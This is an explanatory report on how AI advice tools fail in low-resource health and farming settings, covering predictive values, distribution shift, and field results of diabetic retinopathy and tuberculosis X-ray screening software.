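# Health and farming advice from AI in low-resource settings: what field deployments show about failure

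## What these systems do and how their advice can fail

Clinics, health workers and farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice that elsewhere comes more often from a doctor or an agronomist. The software reads X-rays and photographs, gives feedback on a clinician's notes, identifies the disease on a leaf, or answers questions typed or spoken into a phone. Much of it is meant for low-resource settings, where trained staff, equipment, connectivity or money for care or farm advice is scarce.

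Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors for every 10,000 people in 2023 and South Asia had 10.0, compared with 36.5 in high-income countries, according to Knight, Bienhoff and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex*. Extension agents, who bring farming advice to farmers, are also scarce. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the ratio in most countries at one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers. In *Grounding AI in practice*, an article for the International Food Policy Research Institute, Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju say the recommended ratio is about 1:500 but the actual ratio in many countries is closer to 1:5,000. These estimates differ widely, but under either one an agent doesn't have time to visit each farm regularly.

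Human advice in these places also fails often, so an error rate for AI advice means little without a human baseline. Health workers in Africa correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, according to *Africa's health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026), WHO's summary of one of its reports. Together, these figures imply that about a quarter of patients get both the right diagnosis and the right treatment.

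### Three kinds of system

An image classifier takes a photograph or scan and returns a label or a score. Developers train it on images that experts have labelled, until it reproduces the experts' labels on new images. In clinics the images show retinas, chests or the cervix, and on farms they mostly show leaves. The range of answers is narrow, so a classifier built for five cassava diseases will usually pick one of the five even when a sixth caused the spots.

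Decision support is software that advises a health worker, who makes the final decision. Older versions followed fixed rules, while newer ones use a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. The health worker is often not a doctor. In Kenya, they may be a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and diagnoses and prescribes independently. Clinical officers are the main users of AI Consult, an LLM tool that *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated in 16 Kenyan clinics.

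Chatbots answer patients or farmers with no professional in between. The chatbot from Digital Green, a technology non-profit, has reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, according to the World Bank. Many such chatbots use retrieval, which means the software looks up passages in a chosen document collection and gives them to the LLM before it answers. Farmers and patients can also ask a general-purpose assistant, an LLM product that a company offers to the public for any question, rather than one built for a specific clinical or farming task.

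### The path of a piece of advice

A nurse might type a child's symptoms into a decision-support tool, or a farmer might send a chatbot a photo of a spotted tomato leaf. In both cases, the advice passes through six steps and can go wrong at any of them.

1. Input: the photograph, reading or description that goes in. The nurse may leave out three days of diarrhoea because the mother came about the cough.
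2. Model: the software turns the input into a score, a label or a text. It may match the leaf spots to the wrong disease. An LLM may also produce a hallucination, which is fabricated or false content that the model presents as fact.
3. Advice: the wording that reaches the user. It can be true and still useless. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, contrast "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare, 21 and 45 days after transplanting.
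4. The user's decision: the nurse or farmer follows the advice, adapts it or ignores it. The nurse may give up a correct diagnosis of her own for a wrong one from the software.
5. Outcome: the child recovers or does not, the crop survives or does not. Correct advice to go to hospital achieves nothing if the family cannot pay for the journey.
6. Feedback to the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the software. If the child gets worse and the family goes to a different clinic, the operator's records still show a completed consultation.

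Errors do not simply add up along this path, because an alert nurse at the fourth step can stop a bad recommendation, and a blurred photograph at the first can make an excellent model fail. A good result at one step is therefore weak evidence about the next. Failed feedback seldom harms the current patient, but it leaves every other fault in place for later patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity and what a positive result means

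Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it clears. Researchers calculate both using people whose true status they already know. A health worker knows the test result but not whether the patient has the condition, so she needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition.

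It is easy to mistake one for the other. A screening test for prostate cancer comes back positive in about 86% of patients who have the cancer, and many people would conclude that a positive result almost certainly means cancer. That inference is wrong, as *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* explains, because the answer also depends on specificity and on prevalence, the share of the tested population with the disease. The relation is

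PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

The top line counts the people whom the test flags correctly. The bottom line counts everyone it flags. With a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, 1,000 tests give these results:

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Missed | 10 | 1 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
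| PPV | 90 / 180 = 50% | 9 / 108 = 8% |

Both columns describe the same software. At 10% prevalence, half of its flags are correct, but at 1% only one in twelve is, and a clinic must send 108 people for a confirmatory test to find nine cases. Where that test means a day's travel, false alarms account for a large part of the programme's cost. Although the tool is poor at confirming the condition at 1% prevalence, it is very reliable at ruling it out, since only one of the 892 people it clears has the condition.

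Textbook treatments such as *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* treat sensitivity and specificity as known properties of the test and prevalence as uncertain. For software that reads whatever images a field camera produces, sensitivity and specificity can vary too.

### When the cases change

They change because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases developers used to build or test a model and the cases it is later used on. Distribution shift takes three main forms.

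These systems can fail when the inputs they receive in use differ from their training data. For example, a leaf classifier might be trained only on photographs of leaves laid flat on white paper at noon. A farmer might then photograph a leaf still on the plant, at dusk, with weeds behind it. The disease and remedy would be the same, but the training set would contain no similar picture. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that retinal screening software in northern India lost accuracy partly because the cameras in routine use gave poorer images.

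The prevalence of a disease can change even when its appearance doesn't. Suppose a hospital where one patient in ten has tuberculosis lends its X-ray software to a village campaign where one person in a hundred has it. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the PPV drops from 50% to 8%, as in the table. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of an outbreak, which raises prevalence instead. A person the software flags is then more likely to have the disease, but the number of missed cases also grows.

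The right answer for the same input can also change. For example, a brown spot on a bean leaf might call for a fungicide in one district, but for pulling up the plants in the next, where the fungus has become resistant, even though the photographs look the same. Singh and colleagues report that sound advice on rice pests differs substantially between Bihar in India and Western Kenya because the pests and regulations differ. Agweyu and colleagues found that the Kenyan tool flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although that reading is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

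Some of these forms are easier to detect than others. An operator can detect changed inputs from the images alone, and a change in prevalence may show up as a rise or fall in the share of positive results. A change in the link between images and correct answers may leave no trace in the operator's data, because the system still receives the same photographs and gives the same labels, so someone who knows the correct local answers has to check them.

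In practice, these forms occur together. The villagers in the tuberculosis example would probably have earlier and milder disease than the hospital's patients, so sensitivity would fall along with prevalence. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) argue that such mixtures are more common than not in health care, and that the remedy depends on the cause. In their hypothetical example, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails when a second hospital adopts it. Engineers try a standard statistical correction, reweighting the training cases to match the new hospital's data, but it barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the measurements themselves need recalibrating.

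### Relying on advice that one cannot check

Over-reliance means acting on wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias when the advice comes from a machine. Under-reliance means ignoring correct advice. The rate at which users accept the software's suggestions cannot separate the two, because 80% acceptance is excellent if the software is right and alarming if it is wrong. A useful study has to judge the advice first, then report separately how users responded to correct and incorrect advice.

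Low PPV leads to under-reliance. In the 1% column above, a nurse who dismisses every flag will be right eleven times out of twelve, but she will miss all nine cases that the software correctly flagged. Mirugwe recounts that the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system for hospitals, produced so many false alarms that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Telling such staff to trust the software more would be poor advice until the alarms improve.

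Users could avoid both errors if they could verify the advice before acting on it, or soon enough afterwards to change course. Three things can prevent this. First, the user may lack the expertise. A community health worker with a few weeks' training cannot recheck an X-ray the way a radiologist can. Second, the user may have no other source within reach. Asking the same chatbot again is little help, because the same model may repeat its mistake. Third, the outcome may come late or have many possible causes. Most coughs clear up whatever the treatment, and a poor harvest may be due to the seed, the rain or the wrong dose of fertiliser.

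How well users can check advice varies. A clinical officer can check a dose against a printed guideline but may have no way to check an unfamiliar diagnosis. Davis and colleagues point out that farmers already exchange advice in WhatsApp and Facebook groups, where other farmers can question it, and that they can go back to a human extension agent with follow-up questions or complaints. But the people who know least about a subject benefit most from advice and are also the least able to catch mistakes in it.

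### What counts as evidence

Outcome trials are the strongest evidence of whether AI advice helps people, followed by process measures and then accuracy studies. Incident reports are evidence on a different question, so they are not part of this ranking.

Accuracy studies compare the software's answers with those of experts. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts, obtained answers from five LLMs and from local clinicians, and had a subset of 524 question–answer pairs scored. Such studies are the quickest way to discover that a model is not good enough, but they cannot show what a health worker would have done with the answer. The headline figure can also give a misleading picture of what the model can do. The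 Epic sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion rather than the patients' physiology.

Process measures record what users did or learned, such as the diagnosis in the notes, the prescription, or whether the farmer sprayed. They cover the fourth step, but the fifth still has to be inferred, even in a randomised trial. In the Chinese trial in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 2,113 people to a consultation with or without a chatbot-based learning session beforehand, and the chatbot group scored higher on health awareness (2.95 against 2.34). This is good evidence that the session raised awareness,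 but it does not show whether anyone's health improved.

Outcome trials randomly assign patients, clinicians or villages to have the software or not, then measure recoveries, deaths, yields or income. They test the whole path up to the fifth step, including what users do with bad advice. Because they are slow, the operator may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. They are also poor at detecting rare harms. After their trial in Kenya, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that detecting a modest difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. When many people benefit, the average can also hide harm to a few.

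A well-documented incident report proves that a failure can happen and may identify the step where it began, which a trial average seldom does. But a report describes a single case, and it cannot be used to estimate how often the failure happens because nobody has counted the consultations that went well. Reports also depend on someone recognising the error, so a small number of them is poor evidence of safety where users cannot verify the advice. For example, a farmer who loses a crop to a wrong dose may blame the weather and never report the error.

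## Eye screening: when clinic photographs differ from the training images

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms at first. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of untreated eyes at the most advanced stage go blind within five years. Laser treatment and injections into the eye make blindness much less likely. Health services therefore try to photograph the retinas of everyone with diabetes regularly, but many lack people who can read the photographs. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020).

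### From photograph to referral

A nurse or technician photographs each retina through the pupil. A wide pupil gives a better picture, so many screening programmes in rich countries use drops to dilate it. Many poorer countries restrict these drops, and staff there take the photograph without dilating the pupil, in a dark room if they have one.

The software first checks whether the photograph is clear enough to grade. If not, it labels the photograph "ungradable", and programmes usually refer the patient to an eye doctor because the eye may still be diseased. If the photograph is clear enough, the software grades the retinopathy as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow). It may also look for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with macular oedema, normally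 get a referral, and doctors call disease at this level "referable".

The developer has to decide how strict the first check should be. A strict check sends healthy people to hospital because their pictures are unclear, while a lax one lets blurred pictures through to the grading stage, which then grades images in which disease may not be visible. Most published accuracy figures cover only the grading stage. *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% from 34 real-world studies, calculated on gradable images, and warns that such figures can make a programme look better than it is.

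### Google's system in Thailand

Google developed its software on more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, a US collection, and further sets from three Indian hospitals. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the software on gradable images from Thailand's national screening programme. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse disease was 97% and its specificity was 96%.

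The next test was in working clinics. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 of them over eight months. Under the existing routine, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually waited another week or two for a reply. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal retina but could not say how severe the disease was. The software was supposed to give an answer in under ten minutes.

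The software often gave no result. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and it rejected more than a fifth of the images. It also ran on remote servers, so the nurses had to upload each photograph over the clinic's internet connection, which took 60 to 90 seconds according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

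When the AI rejected a photograph, the patient was referred to a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs to avoid these referrals, which they resented when they could see no sign of disease themselves. NZ Optics reported in *Adding a human perspective to AI* that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because of the time, cost and travel a referral might involve. Patients who stayed out for this reason are not included in any accuracy figure.

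*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the failure to training on high-quality images, which left the software unable to handle poor ones. Another part of the cause was that Google had deliberately set the software to reject images below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable grades. This check worked as intended, but it rejected one image in five, in places where a rejected image normally meant the patient had to travel. Google first changed the procedure, not the model. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began reviewing each rejected photograph together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

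The fieldwork also showed benefits. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and Beede called her "unstoppable" with the tool. Other nurses hoped the software's results would back up their readings, which doctors tended to dismiss.

A study of the system's accuracy ran alongside the fieldwork. It was probably *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. Although the software had slowed some clinics and made some nurses reluctant, it was better at detecting sight-threatening disease than the regional retina specialists who re-read every image as a safeguard, with a sensitivity of 91.4% against their 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both.

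The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. The accuracy study left out patients whose eyes staff could not photograph, and it referred 31.5% of the rest to a specialist, for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as for retinopathy. No one could have predicted that workload from a specificity of 95%. In a commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the screening's supposed advantages, such as better attendance after an on-the-spot result, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that patients might find no specialist care to attend.

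### Handheld cameras in 20 Indian regions

The Thai nurses worked in clinics and photographed eyes routinely. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues, 2022) examined a harder case, a house-to-house survey in 20 regions of India in which field workers with little training used a handheld camera on undilated eyes. The Singapore Eye Research Institute had built the software, a commercial Zeiss product, on photographs of dilated eyes, so the survey images differed from the training images, a problem called distribution shift.

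The study covered 20,489 eyes. Human graders found referable disease in 772 of them and none in 16,434, and could not read the other 3,283. The software's recall (sensitivity) for referable disease was 62.7%, meaning it flagged about 484 of the 772 eyes and missed about 288. Its precision (PPV) was 29.6%, meaning about 484 of the roughly 1,635 eyes it flagged had referable disease.

The precision is low mainly because only 3.8% of the eyes had referable disease. Based on the counts, the software wrongly flagged only about 6% of the eyes without it. The recall is more concerning because low prevalence does not explain it. Some of the missed eyes may have been marked ungradable, in which case the patients would have gone to hospital anyway, but the published totals do not show how many.

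The quality check performed poorly. The software rejected about 3,650 eyes and the graders rejected nearly as many, but only about 2,140 were rejected by both. The software graded over 1,100 eyes that the graders considered unreadable and rejected about 1,500 that they could read.

The balance also differed greatly between sites, although all used the same software and model of camera. At one site, the software rejected nearly every unreadable eye, but also a quarter of the readable ones. At another, where the graders could not read 39% of eyes, it accepted more than half of those. Staff at neither site could have predicted their results from the national average.

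The comparison was somewhat unfair to the software. The graders could look at every photograph of an eye, while the software received only those centred on the macula, the central part of the retina, and the authors describe their results as a worst case. The graders also disagreed among themselves, so some of the software's apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements about poor photographs. The graders' agreement with each other on referable disease scored 0.60 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the software's agreement with the final grade scored 0.47.

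### Three products on the same eyes

A health service choosing software would like to see competing products tested on its own patients. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in and around Chandigarh, in northern India, in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*. They invited five companies, but one declined and another, whose product had US regulatory approval, dropped out after an interim analysis showed low specificity, leaving three. Companies were also reluctant in London, where only eight of 25 invited products took part in the comparison reported in *Automated retinal image analysis systems*. Companies with weak products have good reason to stay away, so these comparisons probably make the products on the market look better than they are.

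Trained optometrists used a low-cost camera to photograph the eyes of 250 people with diabetes, without dilating their pupils. Graders found retinopathy in 133 eyes. One of the three AI products tested flagged 446 of the 500 eyes, so a clinic using it would refer almost everyone. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96% across the products. The paper's abstract gives a sensitivity range of 60% to 80%, but its discussion gives the highest sensitivity as 97.7%. The higher figure is more plausible because the published percentages for the product that flagged the most eyes are consistent with it detecting 130 of the 133 diseased eyes and wrongly flagging 301 of 351 healthy ones.

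The researchers chose the product with the best overall record. It had a specificity of 96% but a sensitivity of only 68%, because it missed 42 of the 133 diseased eyes. The company spent four months modifying the product, which included training the model further. The researchers then installed it at a community health centre in the Moga district of Punjab, where an optometrist photographed 343 patients.

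Sensitivity for any retinopathy there rose to 99.6%, and specificity fell to 64.7%. Duggal and colleagues credit the extra training for the rise and suggest that cataracts, which cloud the photographs, caused the fall.

The paper's own counts rule this out. The software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so even if all 124 were correct, sensitivity could be no higher than 66%. The likeliest explanation is that someone treated "no disease" as the positive result when calculating these figures, which swaps sensitivity with specificity and PPV with negative predictive value (NPV), the share of cleared eyes that are healthy. Suppose the software found 119 of 184 diseased eyes and wrongly flagged 2 of 452 healthy ones. All four published percentages then follow:

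| Label in the paper | Published figure | Calculation | What it would really measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.6% | 450 / 452 | Specificity |
| Specificity | 64.7% | 119 / 184 | Sensitivity |
| PPV | 87.4% | 450 / 515 | NPV |
| NPV | 98.3% | 119 / 121 | PPV |

The two groups also add up to 636, the number of eyes that the graders could read. This is still an inference from the published counts, and Duggal and colleagues do not confirm it in the paper. If it is right, true sensitivity was about 65%, slightly below the figure before the changes.

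Someone who trusted the published labels when deciding how to use the software would expect it to miss almost nobody and raise many false alarms, and would probably add a second check for the patients it flagged. On the corrected reading, it misses a third of diseased eyes and hardly ever raises a false alarm, so a second check is more useful for the patients it clears. The figures for more serious disease seem to be labelled in the usual way. The software found 79% of eyes with referable retinopathy, but only 9 of the 34 with macular oedema.

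### The audit in Tamil Nadu

Google's software has had a much better record in southern India. Aravind Eye Hospitals, a hospital group in Tamil Nadu, partnered with Google and its sister company Verily in 2018 and has used the software to screen more than 600,000 patients. Brant and colleagues, who include Google and Aravind staff, audited the results.

About once a quarter, they drew roughly 400 images at random from those the software had processed for all its users. Three US ophthalmologists then graded each image. The published audit covers only the sampled images from Aravind, which came from 4,537 patients photographed at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023. Because the images came from routine work, nobody could pick good ones or take extra care over them.

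For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the software had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded four severe cases as "moderate", but that grade still leads to referral, so every patient in the sample with severe disease was referred. Only 3.7% of patients had disease this advanced, and about half of the software's "severe" results were correct.

Several things differed from the weaker deployments. Patients came to hospitals, diabetes clinics or Aravind's vision centres, so field workers did not have to photograph them at home. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them failed, dilated the pupil and tried again. The software's training data included Indian images. There was also more supervision. An ophthalmologist reviewed the vision centres' cases remotely and examined hospital patients in person, and only the diabetes clinics relied on photographs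 and software alone.

No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The camera alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because one of Aravind's three camera models belongs to the same low-cost line that Duggal and colleagues used. Part of the gap comes from the choice of target, since severe retinopathy is easier to see in a photograph than the mild disease that Duggal and colleagues also counted. When Brant and colleagues added macular oedema to severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 95.9%, and 3.7% of the affected patients got no referral.

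The headline figures also exclude images that the software rejected as ungradable. It rejected 20.9% of the sample, and 32.5% among patients over 60, whereas the graders could not read 13.1% of the sample. Based on the published numbers, roughly a dozen of the 146 severe cases appear to have been in photographs that the software rejected. Those patients were due a referral anyway, but the software had not recognised their disease, and the 97.0% figure does not count them.

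The audit also dropped images on which the three graders did not reach a consensus. Images that three ophthalmologists disagree on are probably hard for software too, so removing them is likely to raise the measured accuracy, though it is unclear by how much. The 20-region study instead kept such images and had a senior ophthalmologist settle each disagreement.

### Rejecting a photograph or misreading it

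The software rejected about the same share of photographs in Tamil Nadu as in the Thai clinics, where the rejections had caused so much trouble. But Aravind's staff could dilate the pupil during the same visit. Until Google changed the procedure, Thai patients whose photographs were rejected had to go to another clinic.

The three Indian deployments compare as follows:

| | Nunez do Rio and colleagues | Duggal and colleagues, Moga | Brant and colleagues |
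|---|---|---|---|
| Where and how staff took the photographs | At home, handheld camera, undilated | Health centre, darkened room, undilated | Clinics and hospitals, dilated if needed |
| Unreadable to graders | 16.0% | 7.3% | 13.1% |
| Rejected by software | 17.8% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| Disease counted | Referable | Referable | Severe or proliferative |
| Sensitivity | 62.7% | 78.9% | 97.0% |

The sensitivities in the last row are not strictly comparable because the studies differ in the disease they count and in how they treat diseased eyes that the software rejected. The first study counts these eyes as misses, while the Tamil Nadu audit leaves them out.

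The Moga figures show the opposite fault to the one in Thailand. The software rejected only four of 686 eyes. The graders could not read 50 of the 686, but the software gave a result for 46 of those 50, including all 21 that had cataracts. Nurses would have had no reason to complain, because a grade based on a clouded picture looks the same on the screen as any other.

When the system rejects a photograph, the nurse knows that she has no answer and can take another photograph, dilate the pupil or ask someone. She has no reason to do any of this if the system accepts the photograph but misreads it. Strict rejection of poor photographs is therefore safer where users cannot check the grade, provided that the clinic can offer rejected patients something other than travel elsewhere. If it cannot, the burden falls mostly on older people, whose eyes are the hardest to photograph.

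Better photographs reduce both faults, and they need not involve new software. In the Mohali district of Punjab, Chauhan, Vale and colleagues (2025), in *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, found that about a quarter of their first 80 images were ungradable because daylight in the screening room made pupils shrink. After they blocked the windows, painted the walls and ceiling matt black, hung double curtains and checked the result with a light-meter app, 8.3% of the next 400 images were ungradable. The electricity supply was harder to fix. Power cuts and voltage swings damaged the camera and laptop adapter, and some patients had to come back, until the team installed a voltage stabiliser and a generator.

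### After the referral

The Moga programme referred 64 patients. The researchers telephoned them a month after screening to ask whether they had gone, and reached 28. Nine of those patients had gone. The most common reason among the other 19 was the harvest, which 11 of them gave. Others lacked time, money of their own or a relative to go with them.

Duggal and colleagues count the nine patients, 14% of those referred, as having visited an ophthalmologist. The true figure could be higher, since some of the 36 patients who could not be reached may also have gone. It could also be lower, since the paper's breakdown shows that five of the nine went to facilities that offered no eye care. Either way, more patients were probably lost at this step than through the software's errors, and perfect grading would not have helped farmers who could not leave their fields.

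Distance also keeps people from being photographed at all. Chauhan and colleagues offered screening at a local health centre in one group of villages and at home in another. Of those eligible, 40% declined screening at the centre, mainly because of distance, and 13% declined it at home. But home screening took 48 minutes per person, against 28 at the centre, most homes were too bright for undilated photographs, and patients moved. Screening people at home therefore reaches more of them but produces worse photographs, which is why the images in the 20-region study were so difficult for the software.

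An immediate result may help more patients attend their referrals. Chen and Chen describe a randomised trial in Rwanda in which AI assessment increased referral uptake. They also cite a 2026 meta-analysis that found better uptake in AI-assisted programmes, although the certainty was low and results differed widely between studies. They attribute much of the benefit to reorganised services and better communication with patients.

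Brant and colleagues, reporting on the largest of these programmes, estimate that since 2019 the software has led to referrals for at least 22,200 people in Tamil Nadu with severe or proliferative retinopathy. They do not report how many of those people saw an eye doctor or received treatment.

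## Tuberculosis and cervical screening: cut-off scores, devices and software versions

Retinal software returns a grade, and doctors broadly agree on which grades need a referral. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) instead returns a number, and each screening programme has to choose the cut-off score at which a person gets a further test. That choice roughly determines how many people with TB the programme will miss. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) report in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* that about 2.7 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill with TB in 2023 went undiagnosed or unreported.

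### How a score becomes a referral

The software is called computer-aided detection (CAD). Widely studied products include CAD4TB, from the Dutch company Delft Imaging, and qXR, from Qure.ai in India. A neural network searches a digital X-ray for abnormalities that suggest TB and returns a score from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, depending on the product. People who score above the cut-off give a sputum sample for a confirmatory test, usually Xpert, which detects the genetic material of the TB bacterium.

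The score that detection software gives a chest X-ray is not the probability that the person has tuberculosis. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, by Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), reports on 52,835 people screened with qXR in Uganda. Among those who scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and gave sputum, only 2.9% tested positive. The same score also means different things in different products. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), reports that when researchers in South Africa compared 12 commercial products, a cut-off of 0.5 gave sensitivities from below 50% to 89.1%.

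Since 2021, WHO has recommended that programmes may use CAD software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over in populations that need TB screening, and WHO (2025) maintained this position. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO (2021) rated the certainty of the evidence as low. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the accuracy of three products overlapped so much with that of human readers that WHO's experts saw little difference. The experts added that the comparison may have understated the software's benefit, since in many clinics the person who would otherwise read the X-ray has no radiology training. In June 2025 WHO approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's notice.

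WHO leaves the cut-off to individual programmes, advising them to choose a target sensitivity and then calibrate the cut-off on local data (*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, 2026). One reason is that TB is rarer, and often at an earlier stage, among people screened in the community (prevalence below 5%, by WHO's estimate) than among people who come to a clinic with symptoms (10–20%).

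Using WHO's toolkit, Scott and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 138 people with confirmed TB and 138 without it to calibrate a cut-off. In a community where 1% of people have TB, finding 138 cases means testing the sputum of about 13,800 people. A programme might therefore start with the manufacturer's default. Mozambique's national TB programme did so with qXR, adopting a cut-off of 0.5 until it could calibrate locally, according to *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* (2026).

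### Ten thousand people and two cut-offs

Scott and colleagues tested version 7 of CAD4TB on X-rays from five community screening studies in South Africa, using 501 people with TB and 938 without. At 50, which they give as the developer's cut-off, sensitivity was 62.1% and specificity 89.7%. To reach a sensitivity of 90.4% they had to lower the cut-off to 5, and specificity fell to 44.9%. If a programme screens 10,000 people of whom 1% have TB, those figures give the following results:

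| | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 50 |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 62 |
| Missed | 10 | 38 |
| Flagged without TB (unnecessary sputum tests) | 5,455 | 1,020 |
| Total sputum tests | 5,545 | 1,082 |
| Share of flagged people who have TB (PPV) | 1.6% | 5.7% |

The lower cut-off flags 28 more people with TB and requires 4,463 more sputum tests, or about 160 tests for each extra person.

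The sputum test, Xpert, also makes errors. In Scott and colleagues' calculation, it detects only about two-thirds of the people with TB who take it, so the programme would diagnose 59 people at the lower cut-off and 40 at the higher one. Xpert also gives a false positive in about 2% of people without TB. At the lower cut-off, more than 5,000 people without TB would take the test, and the programme would wrongly diagnose 109 of them, nearly twice as many as it diagnosed correctly. At the higher cut-off, it would wrongly diagnose 20. A lower cut-off therefore takes more laboratory time and leads more healthy people to start TB treatment.

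Giving everyone the sputum test would find 65 cases at $4,698 each. A cut-off of 50 reduces the cost to $2,207 per case, and a cut-off of 5 reduces it to $3,745. Lowering the cut-off from 50 to 5 finds 19 more people and adds about $131,000 to the total cost, or roughly $6,900 per extra case. That may still be good value, since the calculation leaves out the people whom an undiagnosed patient goes on to infect. In a smaller group who had further tests, the cut-off of 5 caught all 44 people who were probably infectious.

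Expert readers faced the same trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. When the experts in these studies counted any abnormality as positive, their sensitivity was 85.6% and their specificity 49.8%. At about the same sensitivity, CAD4TB had a specificity of 54.1%.

The estimate of 5,455 unnecessary tests is probably too high for a programme that screens everyone. Scott and colleagues drew their comparison group from people with both a valid X-ray and a sputum result, and the underlying studies mostly took sputum from people with symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray. The group therefore included few healthy people with clear lungs, who are the easiest for the software to classify correctly as negative. Sung and colleagues included such people and estimated a specificity of 83.6% for qXR at a sensitivity of 89.9%. At that specificity, the example would produce about 1,620 unnecessary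 tests. The products differ, so the gap is not due only to who took part.

In the Ugandan study, nobody tested the sputum of people who scored below 0.1, who made up 83% of those screened. Sung and colleagues assumed that 0.1% of them would have tested positive, and calculated a sensitivity of 89.9%. If the true share was 0.3%, the estimate for Uganda as a whole, sensitivity at the same cut-off would be 74.5%.

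### The same cut-off in different people

Old TB leaves lung scars that can look like active disease on an X-ray. Chen and colleagues reported that, at a cut-off of 0.5, qXR had a specificity of 87.3% in South Africans who had never had TB and 37.3% in those who had. Nearly two-thirds of the people with past but not active TB would therefore have gone for a sputum test.

HIV causes the opposite error. The software misses more cases because TB may produce fewer of the typical signs on an X-ray when HIV has badly weakened the immune system. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues describe, one cut-off gave a sensitivity of 90% in people without HIV and 82% in people with it. Specificity was also lower in people with HIV, at 65% compared with 72%. The drop in sensitivity depends on the product. An analysis of pooled patient data found that HIV lowered sensitivity by about 13 percentage points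 in older versions of CAD4TB and qXR, but found no clear drop in a third product, Lunit INSIGHT.

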